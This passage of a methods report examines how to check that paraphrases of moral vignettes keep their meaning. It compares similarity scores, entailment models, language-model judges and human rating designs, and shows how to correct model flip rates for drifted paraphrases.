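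On a set of English tweets, Shen and colleagues report that human ratings of paraphrase quality correlate at 0.491 with BERTScore and 0.492 with ParaScore. The two metrics were also almost identical on a Chinese set. ParaScore did better only when the researchers added exact copies to the tweets and gave them a human rating of zero (0.496, against 0.316 for BERTScore), so its advantage is mostly in spotting copies. ParaScore improves when it can also compare the rewrite with a good human paraphrase, but moral vignettes rarely come with one.

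The raters in these sets gave one mark for overall quality, so the correlations don't isolate meaning. Shen and colleagues tried to isolate it by selecting pairs of paraphrases that were about equally different from the original in wording but clearly different in meaning. On those tweets the correlation for BERTScore was 0.785. This suggests that BERTScore can detect large differences in meaning, but the selection excluded small ones, which are the usual problem in a paraphrase set.

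### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model is a better match for the truth standard, under which two texts must be true in the same circumstances. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, define two sentences as paraphrases if and only if each entails the other. They argue that a high similarity score doesn't establish this. If *p*(A → B) is the model's estimate that B follows from A, a program can accept the pair when

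min[ *p*(A → B), *p*(B → A) ] ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is the threshold. The two directions fail in different ways, so the pattern of failure helps to diagnose the problem. The scores below are illustrative:

| Original | Rewrite | Original → rewrite | Rewrite → original | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "asks her not to tell anyone" | "asks her to tell no one" | 0.97 | 0.97 | nothing |
| "takes two painkiller tablets" | "takes some tablets" | 0.98 | 0.05 | lost a detail |
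| "takes two tablets" | "takes two morphine tablets" | 0.04 | 0.98 | added a detail |
| "will probably lose his job" | "will lose his job" | 0.10 | 0.93 | lost a hedge |
| "takes two painkiller tablets" | "steals drugs" | 0.15 | 0.05 | replaced the act |

A rewrite that drops a detail, such as "takes some tablets", still follows from the original, but the original doesn't follow from it. A program that tests only whether the rewrite follows from the original will therefore miss every omission.

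The hurried rewrite should fail in both directions. It leaves out Tom's bad back, so the original doesn't follow from it, and it adds an accusation of stealing against Tom, which doesn't follow from the original. The reversed rewrite should also fail in both directions. The free rewrite should pass, provided the model treats "his employment would end" and "he will lose his job" as equivalent.

Real models probably make errors in both directions. Nighojkar and Licato used a version of RoBERTa trained on four collections of entailment examples. They paid online workers up to a dollar to rewrite a sentence so that its structure changed as much as possible but the model still classified it as equivalent to the original. The model rejected 35% of the 5,007 attempts. Some of these were bad paraphrases, but others were presumably good. The model probably also accepted some bad ones, since workers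 could press a button to see what an attempt would earn and revise it until it passed.

The study covers only single sentences. In a five-sentence vignette, one overall score can hide a local change, as it does with embeddings. It is safer to test whether each sentence of the rewrite follows from the whole original, and each sentence of the original from the whole rewrite, and then use the lowest score. The final question needs to be handled separately, because "Should Maya report him?" isn't a statement and nothing follows from it in the ordinary sense.

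Even a perfect entailment model would miss some drift, because entailment concerns what must be true, not what the wording suggests. It would accept "three of the ten kept their jobs" as a paraphrase of "seven of the ten lost their jobs", and probably "turn him in" as a paraphrase of "report him". It would catch a change in tone only when the new wording also adds a fact. For example, it should reject "begs" as a paraphrase of "asks", because a person can ask without begging.

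### What to ask a language model

A language model can in theory check suggestion and tone as well as facts, because the researcher can ask it about them. In published studies, researchers ask quite different questions.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tells a small Qwen model to act as a strict "semantic judge" of whether two sentences express the same meaning. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also uses a "strict" judge and keeps only the paraphrases that it marks "YES". *Same Question, Different Answers* asks its judge the most detailed question. The judge has to consider whether the two texts could replace each other in the same context, and whether they ask the same thing and have the same implications and assumptions. The rewrite also must not add or remove a constraint or change the sentiment.

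These differences could determine whether a judge accepts the hurried nurse rewrite. A judge asked only whether both texts describe the same situation might reasonably accept it, since in both Tom takes medicine from a ward and Maya has to decide whether to report him. A judge also asked to consider sentiment and assumptions has a reason to object to "catches", "stealing" and "begs". Adding "be strict" tells the judge to apply a high standard without specifying what to look for.

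Asking for a percentage is worse. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three models rated the similarity of several versions of an instruction at 81%, 84% and 79% on average. Such numbers are hard to use, because a rewrite that changes two tablets to twenty might deserve 95% for similarity even though it makes the case much worse for Tom. The researchers also had people check whether two versions required the same task, which gives a usable answer.

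The judge can also be inconsistent in the way that the researcher is trying to measure. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how often judges agreed with themselves when their instructions were reworded and when they stayed identical. In judging coherence, rewording lowered the agreement score by 0.181 from its level with identical instructions. In one case, a judge disagreed with itself on more than a fifth of identical prompts. A researcher who relies on a judge's "yes" should therefore ask the question several times, in more than one wording, and read the pair if the answers differ.

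Before trusting a judge, the researcher needs to test it on pairs with known answers, and the choice of pairs determines what the test can show. *Guarding the Meaning* uses a standard set of 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 5. This set is a reasonable test of whether a judge shares people's general sense of similarity, but a weaker test of whether it would notice one altered word that changes who is to blame.

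### Thirty edits that a check should reject

The 30 one-sentence moral scenarios in which "shame" becomes "shave" are a better test. A check that accepts many of these edits as paraphrases is unfit for moral vignettes. They include most of the known trouble spots. In the table, people and GPT-4o mini rate how ethical the behaviour is, from −4 to 4:

| Original | Edit | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
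| rescued an injured kitten from a tree | rescued a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |
| campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | "rightfully convicted" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| left children alone in a hot car for two hours | "two seconds" | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
| tried to find the owner of an expensive briefcase | "its key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |

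The researchers gave 374 Americans either the original or the edited scenarios, and gave both versions to four models. These are the average sizes of the change in rating, ignoring its direction, and the correlations between the ratings of the two versions:

| Who rated the scenarios | Average change | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 |
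| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.99 |

GPT-4o mini rated the edited scenarios almost the same as the originals. CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, hardly differed from ordinary Llama. Both Llama models' ratings changed more than the GPT models' did, but often in response to different edits from the ones that changed people's ratings.

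These results rule out treating a model's unchanged rating as evidence that two texts mean the same. They don't show that the models would fail as judges of equivalence. Each model was rating behaviour, and a model that gives two sentences the same rating might still classify them as different in meaning if given both together. All four models are also old, and current ones may do much better.

### AUGMENT and its 4,452 paraphrases

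The most informative test of a complete filter comes from outside moral judgment. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AUGMENT, which makes five kinds of paraphrase and filters them automatically. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrote short texts from BBQ, a test of social bias, producing up to five versions of each text for each kind of change. Two people judged all 4,452 paraphrases, and a third broke ties. To be valid, a paraphrase had to follow the instruction, sound natural and keep the meaning.

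The filter had an automatic check for each of these three criteria. It required an embedding similarity above 0.75 and rejected any paraphrase that another language model rated much less probable than the original. It also applied a separate rule for each kind of change. For example, it used a grammar program to check for a switch between active and passive. Chataigner and colleagues chose the thresholds that best matched the human judgments.

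In the table, precision is the share of paraphrases the filter kept that people had judged valid, and recall is the share of valid paraphrases that the filter kept. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The first column of figures is estimated from the published rates for the two models.

| Kind of change | Valid before filtering | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal style | about 90% | 92.6% | 90.0% | 91.2 |
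| Prepositions | about 70% | 88.7% | 90.7% | 89.7 |
| African American English | about 75% | 82.7% | 76.5% | 79.5 |
| Synonyms | about 70% | 66.6% | 90.6% | 76.8 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | about 37% | 42.6% | 72.4% | 53.6 |

Most of the formal-style paraphrases were already valid, so keeping all of them would have given a precision of about 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 95, higher than the reported F1 of 91.2. Chataigner and colleagues confirm that no single rule beat this baseline for formal style and that combining the rules made the result worse. The filter helped with preposition paraphrases, but it appears to have removed hardly any of the bad synonym paraphrases.

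Changes of voice, the kind closest to drift in agency, had the lowest score. More than half of the voice changes that the filter kept were invalid, though not always because the meaning had changed. The two models often broke the instructions in other ways, such as by substituting synonyms. People rejected about 67% of GPT-4o's voice changes, and 31% of those rejections were for a change in meaning. If each rejection had one reason, about 21% of all GPT-4o's voice changes altered the meaning. The same calculation gives about 11% for DeepSeek's voice changes, but only 2% and 4% for the two models' changes to a formal style.

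A researcher who wants varied paraphrases of a moral vignette would therefore do well to keep its voice unchanged, or to check by hand any paraphrase that changes it.

The filter mistakenly accepted a synonym paraphrase that changed "interviewing an engineering candidate" to "discussing with an engineering hopeful". Another paraphrase changed "had both missed a lot of work" to "avoided a lot of work". One annotator rejected it for changing the meaning, but the other accepted it. In a moral vignette, that change could turn an ill employee into a lazy one. When people disagree about such cases, the score of a filter that imitates them is also uncertain.

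### The cost of strict filters

The obvious response to all this is to raise the thresholds, but a strict filter also throws away good paraphrases, and not at random. It tends to keep the timid ones. AUGMENT's filter rejected a formal rewrite that people had accepted because its embedding similarity was below 0.75. The original said that a job applicant "completely bombed" part of an interview, and the rewrite said that the applicant "was unsuccessful in that section". (For a moral test the filter may have had a point, since the rewrite is kinder to the applicant.)

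The careful nurse rewrite changes fairly little of the wording. It shares with the original 32 of the 45 distinct words that appear in either text, an overlap of 0.71, which equals the average for reversals in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. The free rewrite has an overlap of only 0.29, so a strict similarity threshold is more likely to discard it, even though it better tests whether a model can recognise the same dilemma in different words.

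Entailment filters can have a similar effect when a program writes the paraphrases. Nighojkar and Licato trained a model called T5 to do the same task as their paid workers. On one set of sentences, the entailment model accepted 60% of T5's attempts and 65% of the workers'. But 82% of the workers' accepted attempts differed enough from the original to earn a reward, compared with only 10% of T5's. Keeping every T5 paraphrase that passed the entailment check would therefore produce a set of mostly near-copies.

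Automatic scores are also least reliable for paraphrases whose wording is far from the original. Shen and colleagues divided their paraphrases into four groups by this distance, and every score they examined this way agreed least with human judgments in the most distant group. A low score for such a paraphrase is therefore weak evidence that its meaning has changed.

All this can make a model look more consistent than it is. If extensive rewrites cause more flips than minor ones, discarding them lowers the flip rate for reasons unrelated to the quality of the paraphrases. Keeping the original text when no paraphrase passes, as AUGMENT does, can also lower the rate. People judged that GPT-4o had produced no valid voice change for about 40% of the texts. If a perfect filter left those texts unchanged and the real flip rate on the other 60% were 10%, the measured rate across all the texts would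 be 6%, ignoring noise.

A researcher can limit the damage by leaving such texts out of the calculation, reporting the word overlap of the paraphrases before and after filtering, and reading a sample of the rejected paraphrases. If many of them are sound, the threshold is too high.

### Checking one feature at a time

A better approach is to stop asking for one overall verdict and check each item on the feature sheet separately. A language model reads one text at a time and answers a short factual question for each feature, with "not stated" as a possible answer. The program then compares the answers for the two texts. For the hurried rewrite, the correct answers would be:

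| Question | Original | Hurried rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| What is Maya's job? | nurse | not stated |
| How does Maya know Tom? | they are colleagues | not stated |
| How does Maya know what Tom did? | she saw him | she saw him |
| What does Tom take? | two painkiller tablets | drugs, amount not stated |
| What reason does Tom give? | his back hurts | not stated |
| What does Tom ask of Maya, and does she promise it? | to tell no one; no promise | to tell no one; no promise |
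| What happens to Tom if she reports him? | he probably loses his job | he loses his job |
| What must Maya decide? | whether she should report him | whether she should report him |

Five of the eight answers differ, and the researcher can see which ones. The reversed rewrite would fail only on the question about Tom's job. The free rewrite would match on all eight despite its low word-count cosine, so this method, unlike similarity scores, doesn't favour rewrites that stay close to the original wording. A longer vignette needs more questions, but each one remains just as sensitive to a change in meaning.

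The sheet covers only what its author thought of, so the model should also make two lists. The first would contain any fact that appears in just one of the texts, which would catch "morphine". The second would contain any word that praises, blames or casts doubt on someone, which would catch "begs". The second list will be less reliable because people disagree about tone.

Small errors also add up. If a sound rewrite has a 98% chance of matching on each of eight questions, and the model's errors are independent, only 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of sound rewrites will match on all eight. Discarding every rewrite with a mismatch would bring back over-filtering, so it is better to send the mismatches to a person, who has to check only one feature in each case.

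No published study seems to have tested this method on paraphrases of moral dilemmas. The study of a dog and a painting in the rain came close, because its two judges checked each rewrite against a written list, but it didn't report how many planted errors they would have caught. The nearest test is in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), which uses pairs of short texts to study how models represent moral content. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in the same form as the human annotators, with separate questions about each pair, such as whether it described someone's conduct. The researchers gave each model the pairs in a different order and didn't reveal the intended categories.

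The researchers point out that a language model's labels alone are not enough for validation. They first compared all three models with the human annotators, and decided to rely on the models for new pairs only if every model passed on all three questions they tested. The same rule should apply to each question on a feature sheet separately, because a model that reliably detects a missing number may still overlook a missing "probably", and a single accuracy figure would hide that. To test a model, a researcher could break one feature at a time in a few dozen vignettes, mix these versions with sound rewrites of varying boldness, and count how many breaks the model catches and how many sound rewrites it wrongly flags.

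## What should human raters be asked?

Researchers usually tune automatic checks to agree with people, as in AUGMENT. What those people notice depends on what the researcher asks them. The researcher can show them both texts and ask whether they mean the same thing (a global question), or ask separately about harm, motive and other features (a feature comparison). The researcher can also give the original to one group and the paraphrase to another, then compare their verdicts (a verdict comparison).

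| Design | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Global question | reversed or missing facts | small changes, and which feature changed |
| Feature comparison | a change in any feature on the form | features nobody listed, and whether a change affects verdicts |
| Verdict comparison | changes that shift people's judgment, even if nobody can name them | changes that cancel out, and the reason for a shift |

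### One question or several

Raters can answer "Do these two texts mean the same?" in seconds, but each rater has to decide what "the same" covers. Comparing the original vignette about the night nurse with the hurried rewrite, in which "Maya catches Tom stealing drugs", one rater may think of the plot and say yes, while another thinks of how guilty Tom seems and says no. Adding up their answers mixes two standards, and the researcher can't tell from a "no" what to repair.

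In a feature comparison, raters still see both texts but answer a narrower question about each feature. They can choose either version or "no difference". For the hurried rewrite, a careful rater would probably answer like this:

| Feature | Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | In which version does Tom do something more serious? | the rewrite |
| Agent | In which version does Maya seem more responsible for what happens to Tom? | the rewrite, if either |
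| Motive | In which version does Tom have the better excuse? | the original |
| Certainty | In which version is Tom more likely to lose his job? | the rewrite |
| Tone | In which version does the writer seem to disapprove of Tom more? | the rewrite |

These questions ask which way the two versions differ, which helps to separate real differences from imagined ones. If 20 raters each see a difference that isn't there, they should split roughly evenly between the two versions, and at least 15 would choose the same version only about 4% of the time. For this to work, the researcher has to vary which text comes first and not reveal which is the original.

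Moral psychologists have long used separate scales. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* uses 150 short scenarios that people rate on 13 scales, including harm, premeditation, benefit to oneself and emotional intensity. By contrast, the five yes-or-no checks in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit concerned the quality of each edit as a whole.

Raters looking for differences will find some in almost any pair. The researcher should therefore test human raters in the same way as an automatic judge, by mixing sound rewrites with ones that contain planted changes, and report how many of each the raters flagged. The global question is useful as a final item, with space to describe any change the form doesn't cover.

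### How psychologists norm moral vignettes

Psychologists who write vignettes have a related problem, because they want two stories to differ in only one respect. Many deal with it by *norming*: they control the text, have a sample of people rate every vignette, and publish the ratings so that other researchers can choose comparable items.

In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 well-known dilemmas in which the reader can kill one person to save several. They cut the English versions to between 93 and 169 words and gave paired versions nearly identical openings. They also replaced "kill" and "save" in the final question with verbs such as "throw" and "keep".

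Christensen and colleagues also fixed some details that earlier researchers had apparently overlooked. In one old dilemma, the reader is inspecting a nuclear plant that seems to have ignored safety rules, and the person to sacrifice is the plant's foreman. That makes the foreman easier to sacrifice than an innocent stranger, so Christensen and colleagues dropped the hint that the plant had ignored the rules. They also deleted promises that "nobody will ever find out", which appeared in only two of the dilemmas.

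They then classified every dilemma by four features. Sixty-two students rated how arousing and how negative each one was, and 43 others said on a seven-point scale whether they would do the deed. All four features made a significant difference to the answers:

| Feature | Average willingness to act (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| The reader causes the death indirectly / directly | 4.72 / 4.07 |
| The victim would die anyway / would otherwise live | 4.63 / 4.15 |
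| The death is a side effect / a means | 4.55 / 4.24 |
| The reader is among those saved / is not | 4.51 / 4.28 |

Philosophers have argued about some of these features for decades, yet the differences are only 0.23 to 0.65 points. These figures are rough because the groups of dilemmas contain partly different stories, but they suggest that a paraphrase could change an important feature and barely shift the average verdict.

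Christensen and colleagues published ratings of each dilemma and the texts in six languages, but their participants read only the Spanish versions. A translation is a kind of paraphrase, so the ratings may not hold for the other five languages. A researcher who paraphrases one of these dilemmas should collect new ratings of both the original and the paraphrase.

Another team of psychologists wrote 132 one-sentence scenarios. Most show one of six kinds of wrongdoing, such as harm, unfairness or disloyalty, and the rest show behaviour that is odd but not immoral. Every scenario begins "You see" and has 14 to 17 words. About 30 people rated each one for how wrong the behaviour was, how easy the scenario was to understand and picture, how common the behaviour was, and how strongly they reacted. They also chose the main reason the behaviour was wrong from a list of the six kinds, or answered that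 it wasn't wrong. The psychologists kept a scenario only if at least 60% of people chose the intended answer and no other answer reached 20%. After a further 416 people had rated all 132, the team published the scenarios with their ratings and recommended 90 of them.

The question about reasons is also worth asking about paraphrases. Suppose people are equally willing to report Tom in both versions, but cite honesty between colleagues in one and danger to patients in the other. The paraphrase has probably changed the dilemma, even though the average verdict is the same. Thirty raters are too few to detect a small change of this kind, because if 60% of them cite a given reason, that figure could be off by about 18 percentage points either way.

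Raters need attention checks, because someone who doesn't read the texts can easily approve every paraphrase. Of the 510 people who signed up for the same project's second round, 94 failed at least one of two checks, and the team excluded them.

### When two raters agree that nearly everything is fine

Suppose two raters read 100 paraphrases and each flags five as changed, but never the same one. They agree on the 90 that neither flagged, so their agreement is 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

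chance agreement = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

If each rater had flagged half the paraphrases instead, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Statisticians call this a paradox of kappa.

The low kappa here reflects a real problem rather than a quirk of the formula, because the raters agree only about what is fine and never about what might be wrong. Kappa is also unstable here, since one shared flag would raise it to 0.16 and three would raise it to 0.58. Researchers should therefore publish the counts behind it, especially the number of shared flags.

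Shared flags also give a rough estimate of how many changed paraphrases both raters missed. If each rater flags five paraphrases and three are the same, each found 60% of what the other found. If each also found about 60% of the total, the total is about eight. Together they flagged seven, so they probably missed one. This assumes that every flag is correct and that the raters miss changes independently. Both are likely to miss subtle changes, so the number missed could be higher.

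The calculation doesn't work when the raters share no flags. The ten flags could all be false alarms, or each rater could be catching a few of many defects. Someone has to reread the ten paraphrases to find out.

### What a clean sample of 100 shows

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a share *d* of all the paraphrases contain drift, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 is

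(1 − *d*)¹⁰⁰

If 3% of the paraphrases are defective, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing no defects. A sample of 100 with no defects is therefore still compatible with a defect rate of nearly 3%. In a collection of 8,000 paraphrases, that would be up to 240 whose meaning has drifted. To rule out a rate above 1%, the researcher would need a sample of about 300 with no defects.

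That assumes the raters catch every defect. If they miss 30% of planted changes, finding no defects in a sample of 100 is compatible with a defect rate of about 4%.

### Why one person should not judge both versions

In a verdict comparison, the researcher randomly assigns people to read either the original or the paraphrase, asks everyone what Maya should do, and compares the average answers. Because participants don't have to identify what changed, this can reveal changes in meaning that no one thought to ask about on a rating form.

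The same rater shouldn't judge both versions, because reading the first can influence their verdict on the second. A rater who has just said that Maya should stay silent will recognise the story and may repeat the answer to look consistent, which hides drift. Another may notice the new wording and give a different answer because they guess the researcher expects one.

The two ways of running the experiment also produce effect sizes that look comparable but aren't. McDonald and colleagues found an average framing effect of 0.50 when separate groups read the two versions and 0.67 when the same people read both. They warn against concluding that the effect is stronger in the same people. With separate groups, *d* is the average shift divided by how much people differ from one another. With the same people, it is the average shift divided by how much their individual shifts differ. If everyone's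 two ratings have a correlation of *r*, and both sets are equally spread out, then

*d* (same people) = *d* (separate groups) / √[2 × (1 − *r*)]

With a correlation of 0.8, a shift of 0.50 becomes 0.79, although nobody's opinion has moved any further.

When separate groups read the two versions, opposite changes in judgment cancel out in the averages. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore tested the same people on both versions for four types of framing effect. A researcher testing paraphrases this way could leave a few weeks between the two versions and hide them among other vignettes. Some people should get the identical text both times, to measure how much answers change even when the wording doesn't.

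A scale is better than a yes-or-no question for this comparison. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing's effect on the strength of people's moral intuitions matters even if the intuitions themselves stay fairly stable. A count of "yes" answers would not show that a paraphrase had weakened "definitely report him" to "report him, I suppose".

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

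Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that finding no significant difference between the two groups does not show that the texts are equivalent. A non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference, and a small study often gives this result even when a difference exists. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on non-significance.

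Christensen and colleagues mistake a nonsignificant difference for equivalence. They asked 22 people a short final question and 21 people a longer one, which spelled out the accidental harm in some dilemmas (for example, "which will leave the injured without air"). Because the average answers did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.688), Christensen and colleagues conclude that the two formats "are equivalent". But the published result is compatible with a difference of up to about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than most framing effects. They also found no sign that the longer question mattered more in the dilemmas where it added this detail, but that comparison can't rule out a sizeable effect either.

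To support a claim of equivalence, a researcher can use the *two one-sided tests* procedure:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin *m*, the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Test whether the true difference is greater than −*m*.
3. Test whether it is less than +*m*.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes, the tests use

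*t*_lower = (*M*₁ − *M*₂ + *m*) / [*s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

*t*_upper = (*M*₁ − *M*₂ − *m*) / [*s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

With groups of about 100 or more, *t*_lower has to be at least about 1.65 and *t*_upper at most about −1.65. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

Lakens gives an example from moral psychology. A small study had reported that exposure to organic food made people judge others more harshly. In a larger replication, 95 people in the control group gave an average rating of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and 89 people exposed to organic food gave 5.22. The standard deviation was 0.894 and the margin was 0.384 points. This gives

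*t*_lower = (0.03 + 0.384) / 0.132 ≈ 3.14

*t*_upper = (0.03 − 0.384) / 0.132 ≈ −2.69

Both tests succeed, so the replication rules out an effect larger than 0.384 points in either direction. It doesn't show that the effect is exactly zero, which no experiment can do.

The cost depends mainly on the margin. If the margin is in standard deviations and the true difference is zero, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of success is about

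*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / *m*²

For a margin of 0.3, this is 17.1 / 0.09 ≈ 190. The next table gives the exact sample sizes from Lakens. Its last column is for a dilemma that splits people evenly, and uses the same bell-curve conversion as the earlier table of framing effects.

| Margin (standard deviations) | People per group | Range of "yes" answers that counts as equivalent to 50% |
|---|---|---|
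| 0.5 | 70 | 31% to 69% |
| 0.3 | 191 | 38% to 62% |
| 0.2 | 429 | 42% to 58% |
| 0.1 | 1,713 | 46% to 54% |

Even with these numbers, one in five perfect paraphrases would fail the test. If the true difference were a harmless 0.1 standard deviations, a margin of 0.3 would require about 310 people per group instead of 191.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin should use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. This is practical advice for psychology in general, but it suits paraphrases poorly because a smaller sample would make the standard more lenient. With 100 people per group, the margin would be 0.414, so a paraphrase could raise the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 66% and still count as equivalent.

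A full verdict comparison therefore requires many people. With twenty vignettes, each in six versions (the original and five paraphrases), a margin of 0.3 would require 6 × 191 = 1,146 people, each judging one version of each vignette, for a total of 22,920 verdicts. The feature comparison would require 1,000 answers, with two raters answering five questions about each of the 100 paraphrases. It makes sense to use the feature comparison for every paraphrase and the verdict comparison only for a random sample and the disputed cases.

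Recruiting raters online should be acceptable. McDonald and colleagues found nearly the same average framing effect online and in person (0.503 and 0.499), and no significant difference between students and other people.

### People react to wording even when the case is the same

A more fundamental problem with comparing verdicts is that people show framing effects. A shift in raters' verdicts doesn't prove that the paraphrase changed the dilemma, because the raters could equally be reacting to the wording, which is the same fault the researcher is looking for in the model.

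The effect extends beyond the disease problem. In separate-group experiments, McDonald and colleagues found an average effect of 0.55 for the original disease problem and 0.46 for all other scenarios, including variations on the original. When no human lives were at stake, the average was 0.43. These figures are too high because they don't correct for unpublished studies. With that correction, the overall estimate is 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28).

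A researcher can't subtract a standard amount for framing, because the effect varies too much. Based on the spread that McDonald and colleagues report, the true effect in individual experiments would range from about −0.1 to 1.1 before the correction. An observed shift of 0.3 could therefore come entirely from framing, entirely from drift, or from both.

Demaree-Cotton estimates that about 80% of people would give the same moral judgment in either frame, and she thinks this probably makes such judgments reliable enough to be justified unless there is a reason to doubt them. Her average leaves out 12 comparisons in her table that had no significant effect. Including their raw differences lowers the average share of changed judgments from 20% to about 16%. Both estimates of changed judgments are minimums, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

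Demaree-Cotton also expects framing to matter less in everyday cases that people have strong opinions about, though she says this needs testing. If she is right, verdicts about Maya and Tom should be steadier than verdicts about trolleys.

Deleting every paraphrase that shifts people's verdicts would be a mistake. If people call it wrong to divert the trolley when the text says "kill" but not when it says "save", Demaree-Cotton would attribute the difference to an error in their judgment, because on her view both texts describe the same case. A consistency test should include such pairs. Without them, a model that had learned people's framing errors would look consistent, and a model without those errors would get no credit for avoiding them.

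### Reading the two comparisons together

The best reply is to interpret the verdicts alongside the feature comparison. A rater who sees both "200 will be saved" and "400 will die", and knows that 600 lives are at stake, can do the subtraction, whereas someone who reads only one of the texts can't compare them. Raters can therefore recognise that two wordings describe the same facts even if either wording would have swayed their own verdict. McDonald and colleagues say that whether two frames are equivalent has to be settled case by case, and a feature comparison is a way to do that.

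| Feature comparison | Verdict comparison | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| no difference | equivalent | a sound paraphrase | keep it |
| no difference | shifted | a framing effect, or a change the raters missed | reread it, and keep it with a label if nothing turns up |
| difference | equivalent | a change that has little effect or that another change offsets | repair it |
| difference | shifted | drift, perhaps with some framing | repair or discard it |
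| either | undetermined | too few people | rely on the feature comparison or recruit more |

The third row matters for rewrites like the hurried one, whose changes push the verdict in opposite directions, so comparing verdicts alone might not reveal them.

The second row is the hardest to interpret. Asking readers for their reasons can help. If readers of the paraphrase mention danger to patients and readers of the original don't, the raters have probably missed a change in the stakes. If both groups give the same reasons but weigh them differently, framing is the more likely explanation.

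Tone remains a difficulty, because careful raters will say that "saved" and "die" differ in tone. More data won't settle whether that difference counts as drift, so the researcher has to decide before seeing any results. If the paraphrases are supposed to keep tone constant, the pair fails. If the aim is to test whether framing changes a model's answers, the pair belongs in the test, but in a separate group from the ordinary paraphrases. The researcher can then also check whether the same changes in wording that sway people change the model's answers.

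## How much measured inconsistency comes from the paraphrases?

Even careful checking leaves some bad paraphrases in a large set, but a researcher who knows roughly how many remain can correct the flip rate for them. Suppose a share *d* of the paraphrases contain drift, and the model flips on a share *f* of the sound paraphrases and a share *g* of the defective ones. The observed flip rate is then

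*F* = (1 − *d*) × *f* + *d* × *g*

and the flip rate on sound paraphrases is

*f* = (*F* − *d* × *g*) / (1 − *d*)

For example, suppose a model flips on 10% of all paraphrases, 8% of them contain drift, and drift flips the verdict half the time. Then

*f* = (0.10 − 0.08 × 0.50) / 0.92 ≈ 6.5%

The defective paraphrases make up only 8% of the set, but they produce 40% of the flips (0.04 / 0.10).

Researchers seldom know *g*. If every defective paraphrase flipped the verdict, *f* would be about 2.2%, and if none did, it would be about 10.9%. The upper figure is unrealistic because a paraphrase that changes the case should flip the verdict at least as often as one that doesn't, so *f* should be no higher than the observed 10%.

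The defect rate is uncertain too. If readers find drift in 8 of 100 randomly chosen paraphrases, the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%. Even if *g* were known to be 50%, *f* could be from about 3% to 8%.

Defects distort the result much more when the model is steady. This table keeps the defect rate at 8%:

| Observed flip rate | *f* if defects never flip the verdict | *f* if they flip it half the time | *f* if they always flip it |
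|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.4% | 1.1% | impossible |
| 10% | 10.9% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 32.6% | 28.3% | 23.9% |

The impossible case is one where the defects alone would produce more flips than the researcher observed. The correction hardly matters for a model that flips 30% of the time, but it could remove most of the apparent inconsistency for one that flips 5% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 7.5% flip rate for small edits is low enough for this to be a concern.

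Some studies count a model as consistent on a vignette only if it gives the same verdict on every wording, and others report the largest difference between any two wordings. One bad paraphrase can spoil either result. With five paraphrases per vignette, a defect rate of 8% and independent defects, the share of sets that contain at least one defect is

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%

Some vignettes are harder to paraphrase than others, so defects probably cluster. Fewer sets would then contain a defect, but those sets would contain several.

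The corrected rate still includes the noise floor. Suppose a model's verdict differs between two runs of the same text with probability *n*, and a sound rewording reverses its usual verdict with probability *w*. For a yes-or-no question,

*f* = *w* × (1 − *n*) + (1 − *w*) × *n*

because a random change can also cancel a real one. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*f* − *n*) / (1 − 2*n*)

With *f* at 6.5% and a noise floor of 3%, *w* is about 3.7%. In this example, the wording accounts for well under half of the 10% the researcher first observed. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all vignettes are equally noisy.

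### A stricter filter for maths questions

*Same Question, Different Answers* is the most direct test of how much bad paraphrases matter, though it uses factual and mathematical questions instead of moral ones. It used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions from four collections. Each prompt included a random hint, such as to reorder the clauses, switch between active and passive voice, or sound polite or confident. A confident tone is harmless in a math problem but would count as drift in many moral vignettes.

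A program then discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether the rest kept the original's meaning, and an entailment model had to classify the original and the paraphrase as each following from the other.

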